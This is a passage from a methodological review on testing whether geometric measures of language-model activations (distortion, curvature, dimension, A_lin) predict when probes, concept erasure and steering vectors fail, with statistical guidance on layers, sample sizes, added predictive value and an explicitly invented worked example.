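| A_lin | Prompts with one-token answers, and the output matrix | About 10% more than running the prompts | Which answers respond to steering, and at which layers | Yes, the correct answers | No |
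| Early hidden states | Activations for six tokens, with and without steering | A short run per strength, plus a large training set | Whether an attempt is too weak, successful or too strong | Yes, to build the vector, plus labelled outcomes for training | Yes |
| Feature statistics | A sparse autoencoder and ordinary text | Low per feature, after steering a few hundred features to fit the predictor | Side effects | No | Only to fit the predictor |

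## Testing a diagnostic and deciding what to do with its reading

Most of the evidence on curved concepts comes from a few cases, such as weekdays and ages, whose shape the researchers already knew. Testing whether a geometric measure predicts failure requires many concepts, an outcome measure chosen in advance, and a comparison with simpler predictors.

### A protocol

The test has six steps:

1. Define failure for the tool, including a cut-off, before looking at any results.
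2. Choose a few dozen concepts that share one task format, with the same number of possible answers and the same prompt templates.
3. Split each concept's prompts in half. Use one half to compute the measure and the simpler predictors and to build the tool. Score the tool on the other half.
4. Recompute the measure on flat Gaussian data with the same covariance, and repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels.
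5. Set the prediction rule, such as a threshold, on some of the concepts and apply it unchanged to the others.
6. Compare the predictions with the base rate and with those of the simpler predictors.

The outcome in step 1 differs between tools. For a probe, it can be the AUC on prompts from new templates. For erasure, it is how much better the best newly trained reader scores on the real labels than on shuffled ones. For steering, it should be the model's own output. Raval and colleagues also scored steering with linear classifiers trained on last-layer activations, but an activation can cross such a classifier's boundary without changing what the model writes.

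Predictions of steering failure should also be compared with a base rate. Fan and colleagues excluded cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept. Across all steering strengths, 11 to 23% of the remaining attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method, so always predicting failure would be right 77 to 89% of the time. The success rate was 7 to 15% for surface features such as emojis and 13 to 30% for features of the conversation such as asking a clarifying question, so a measure that only distinguished these two types of concept would appear to predict steerability.

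This is the reason to use one task format, as Billa did with the controlled families. The result then applies only to that format, so it helps to add a second set of concepts in another format. Holding out whole concepts also matters, because Fan and colleagues' predictor did worse on new concepts than on new prompts for familiar ones.

Duan decided in advance how to grade the screening results. A result was "strong" if the features predicted to be clean did significantly better on both stability and collateral, "partial" if they did so on only one, and "weak" otherwise. With the main set of predictors, the result was "strong" only for GPT-2 Small and "partial" for the other three models. Setting the rule beforehand made it harder to present whichever measure improved as the one that mattered. Duan also checked whether the groups of features differed in how strongly they changed the output.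 They did in Pythia-70M, so its gain in stability may partly reflect stronger effects.

For step 4, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running an interpretability method on both the real model and "null models", such as networks with random weights, partly trained networks, randomly rotated activations and shuffled labels. Rotation doesn't change distances, dimension or curvature, so it can't serve as a control for measures of them. Shuffling labels doesn't affect a distortion ratio averaged over random pairs of activations, because the ratio doesn't use labels. A network with random weights is a more informative control. If the trained network's ratios match those of the random one, they probably reflect the prompts or the architecture rather than anything the model learned.

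### Why layers are not separate cases

A researcher who tests 24 concepts at 32 layers has 768 pairs of measurements but far fewer independent cases. Each layer adds an update to the running total from the layer before, so activations at adjacent layers are very similar. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is often close to 1 in Llama and Qwen models.

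Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarise this similarity in one number. Let ρ(k) be the average similarity of layers k apart, on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. For a model with L layers, the effective depth is

L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), with k running from 1 to L − 1.

The effective depth of a model with L layers is L if the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. If every pair of layers in a 32-layer model had a similarity of 0.6, the effective depth would be 1.6. Gahtan and colleagues measured values between 1.15 and 2.30 in the models with at least 7 billion parameters, which have 32 to 64 layers.

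The paper warns against treating the effective depth as a strict sample size. Even if every layer made an unrelated update, the effective depth would be below 2, because each layer's activations include the updates from earlier layers. Steering results can also change more abruptly between layers than the activations do. A researcher therefore shouldn't replace 32 with 1.6 in a significance test, but counting 32 independent cases is also clearly wrong.

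Treating each pair of dataset and layer as an independent case makes results look too precise. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports a linear correlation of 0.69 between signal-to-noise ratio and steerability in Llama-3.1-8B, over all such pairs. The published 95% interval, 0.65 to 0.74, is about as narrow as 500 independent cases would give. If only the 38 datasets count as independent, the interval is roughly 0.48 to 0.83. Resampling whole datasets, each with all its layers, would give a more realistic interval.

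Depth can also create a correlation where none exists within a layer. Suppose a curvature estimate equals the layer number and the steering effect equals the square of the layer number, for unrelated reasons. Over 32 layers, their correlation is 0.97. Subtracting each layer's average over all concepts from both quantities removes this shared trend. In *Signatures of Steerability*, the linear correlation between intrinsic dimension and steerability ranged from 0.16 to 0.39 across the six models. With all the models pooled, it was only 0.07 after the researchers removed differences between layers.

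The simulations have a similar problem, even though they involve no layers. Across all settings, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of −0.42 with how well the steering vector matched the true direction, but the median correlation within a fixed setting was only 0.006. The overall correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between settings, and dimension was almost no help in predicting success within a typical setting.

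Shuffling the layers within each concept is a poor control because it destroys the smooth change from layer to layer and makes chance correlations look rarer than they are. A better control pairs one concept's curvature across all layers with another concept's steering results. This preserves the smoothness and the trend with depth, so the real pairings should correlate more strongly than the swapped ones only if the measure contains information specific to the concept.

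### Testing a rule for choosing layers

A measure can correlate with performance across layers and still pick a bad layer. The relevant outcome is regret, the difference in score between the best layer and the chosen one. Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *LAYERSCOPE*, computed it for seven video and multimodal models on three classification and clustering tasks:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Average regret, in percentage points |
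|---|---|
| Highest local dimension | 9.97 |
| Lowest local dimension | 4.47 |
| Final layer | 2.49 |
| Highest RankMe | 1.43 |

RankMe estimates how many directions the activations use across the whole dataset. Choosing a layer by RankMe beat using the final layer in 8 of 21 comparisons, tied in 9 and lost in 4. If the two rules were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would occur about 39% of the time, so RankMe's advantage is uncertain. Choosing by local dimension did worse than using the final layer, whether the rule picked the layer with the highest or the lowest value. In one model, the rank correlation between local dimension and performance was 0.94 on one task and −0.66 on another.

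A retrieval test in the same study shows most clearly that a measure can correlate with performance and still be a poor way to choose layers. Retrieval was generally better at pairs of text and video layers whose activations had similar distributions. The median rank correlations between the distance separating those distributions and retrieval performance were −0.69 and −0.77 on two benchmarks. Yet choosing the pair with the smallest distance gave an average regret of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for the models' default outputs.

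Combining measures has worked better than using a single one for choosing layers to probe. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested an index that adds up three properties of the variance spectrum, a TwoNN dimension estimate and a mild preference for layers about four fifths of the way through the network. Over 383 combinations of text encoder, dataset and test settings, the layers it chose without using labels beat the final layer by 1.2 percentage points, out of a possible 3.0. The best single measure gained 0.45 points, and several other single measures did worse than the final layer.

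This is good evidence that geometry can help choose a layer, though the 383 combinations share models and datasets, so they are not independent either. The index includes a preference for a certain depth, so the natural baseline is to always choose the layer at that depth. Removing any one component made the index worse, which suggests that the components other than the depth preference are useful too.

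### How many concepts are enough

If concepts are the independent cases, their number sets a high bar. For a linear correlation to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, it must exceed:

| Number of concepts | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.40 |
| 38 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

With four concepts, even a perfect rank correlation isn't significant, because 2 of the 24 possible orders are perfect in either direction, which gives p = 0.083. With 24 concepts, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be quite strong or too weak to be of much use. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of 24 concepts would detect it about 30% of the time, and it would take about 85 concepts to detect it 80% of the time.

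A researcher who tries several measures needs even stronger evidence that any one of them works. If they test 20 independent combinations of measure, layer and neighbourhood size, and none has any predictive value, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%.

### Requiring added value

A geometric measure may predict failure only because it overlaps with something simpler. Take three invented correlations. The distortion ratio has a correlation of −0.50 with steerability, class separation has one of 0.70 with steerability, and the two predictors have one of −0.60 with each other. The correlation between distortion and steerability with separation held constant is

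(−0.50 + 0.60 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.70²)) = −0.14.

Separation alone explains 49% of the variance in steerability, and adding distortion raises this to 50%. Distortion's correlation of −0.50 with steerability would have been significant with 24 concepts, but distortion would have added almost nothing to a prediction based on separation.

A full test fits two models to the same training concepts. One uses class separation, directional agreement and output alignment, and the other adds distortion, dimension or curvature. The researcher then compares the models' errors on held-out concepts, because adding three useless predictors to three existing ones would by chance explain an average of 15% of the remaining variance among 24 training concepts.

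None of the steering studies discussed so far reports this comparison for distortion or extrinsic curvature. *Signatures of Steerability* reports weak correlations for intrinsic dimension, so intrinsic dimension is unlikely to contribute much, at least for steering on multiple-choice questions.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 24 concepts steering vectors will fail for. The numbers here are invented. A vector fails if, at every tested strength, it gives a coherent answer with the concept on fewer than half of 20 new prompts. The researcher has used an earlier set of concepts to choose the rule "predict failure if the distortion ratio is above 1.3".

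| | Steering failed | Steering worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio above 1.3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Ratio of 1.3 or less | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 9 | 15 | 24 |

The rule flags six of the nine failures and wrongly flags three of the 15 successes. It is right for 18 of the 24 concepts (75%), three more than always predicting success would be (62.5%). Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, gives p = 0.036. Of the nine flagged concepts, 67% failed, but with so few the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 88%.

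The gain means much less if the researcher chose the 1.3 cutoff by looking at these same 24 concepts. A useless measure would then appear to gain three or more concepts 10% of the time, or about 20% if the researcher could also decide afterwards whether high or low ratios predict failure. The distortion ratio may also add little to a measure the researcher already has. If class separation alone is also right for 18 concepts and the two together are right for 19, the ratio has added one correct prediction.

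The definition of failure can matter as much as the predictor. Billa's results for 24 real concept families in Gemma-2-2B can also be used to test the recommended rule, which predicts success if peak A_lin is above 0.1. If success means raising the target's probability by at least 0.02, the rule is right for 20 families, compared with 12 for always guessing the same outcome. If the required rise is 0.1 instead, the rule is right for 17, fewer than the 19 for always predicting failure. The rank correlation is 0.86 in both cases.

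Cost is the last part of the invented example. Suppose that the distortion ratio with its flat controls takes two minutes per concept, and a small steering trial takes five. Trying all 24 concepts takes 120 minutes. Measuring all 24 and trying only the 15 unflagged ones takes 48 + 75 = 123 minutes, and it also discards three concepts that would have worked. In general, if a measurement costs s, a trial costs t and the rule flags a share q of the concepts, screening saves time only if

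s < q × t.

Here q × t is 0.375 × 5, or 1.9 minutes, slightly less than the measurement takes. If each trial instead took an hour of human rating, screening would cut the total from 24 hours to 15.8, but it would still lose the same three concepts.

### From readings to actions

A small trial often takes little effort, so it comes first whenever possible. The other rows apply when the linear tool fails or a trial would take too much effort.

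| Reading | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The linear tool works on new prompts | Use it, even if the representation is curved | Evidence |
| Separation, agreement or A_lin is low at this layer but higher at another | Change layer | Evidence, mainly for steering |
| The concept needs two coordinates or forms separate clusters | Use several directions | Evidence for probes, reasoning for steering |
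| The values have a known order, a fitted shape also holds for held-out values, and the intermediate values matter | Follow a fitted curve | Evidence for concepts of known shape |
| New readers recover the concept after linear erasure | Use nonlinear erasure and test again | Evidence |
| The distortion ratio or curvature exceeds its flat control, with no other warning | Run a direct trial | Reasoning |
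| The readings disagree, or change with the metric or neighbourhood size | Run a direct trial | Reasoning |

Billa's demonstration supports changing the layer. Adding a vector from "London" to "Paris" at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B left the completions unchanged. Adding one at layer 22, where A_lin was highest, made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris". The same contrast appeared in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

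Using several directions worked for reading the weekday circle. Steering with a separate vector for each cluster is reasonable, but the Curveball experiments did not include it. The case for steering along a curve comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who used concepts with a known order or grid layout. For an unfamiliar concept with a high distortion ratio, the table's recommendation is therefore a trial.

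The seven weekdays lead to different actions depending on the task:

- To read whether a day falls on the weekend, use one linear probe.
- To read which day it is as a position on the circle, use two directions.
- To erase "weekend", use a nonlinear method.
- To move Monday to Thursday, add the difference between them.
- To pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way, follow the circle.

The mean distortion ratio is 1.15 in every case, so it could not have selected among these actions.

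### When prediction is worth having

Prediction is most useful when each trial takes a lot of compute or there are many trials to run. Testing 150 concepts at 32 layers and 10 strengths, with 20 prompts each, would take 960,000 generated answers. Even a mediocre predictor could help choose which combinations to try first, since a bad ranking would waste time but not rule anything out. Billa estimates that computing A_lin takes about one-thirtieth of the compute needed to search every layer of a 32-layer model. The first screening can also use a smaller model. Across the controlled families, A_lin in Qwen-1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in Llama-8B.

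The best predictor may change with the model, as it did for side effects in Duan's study. Researchers who move to a new model should expect to refit the rule using some direct trials on that model, and to count those trials in the comparison.

Prediction would be most valuable where nobody can check the outcome directly, such as whether an untried reader could recover an erased concept, or whether a steering vector will still work in a rare and dangerous situation. Diagnostics are also hardest to validate in these cases, because researchers can test them only on outcomes that are easier to observe and must assume that the relationship carries over. That assumption can fail even between similar outcomes. For example, the geometric markers that Chou and colleagues found for performance on new image classes did not carry over to blurred and noisy images of the original classes.
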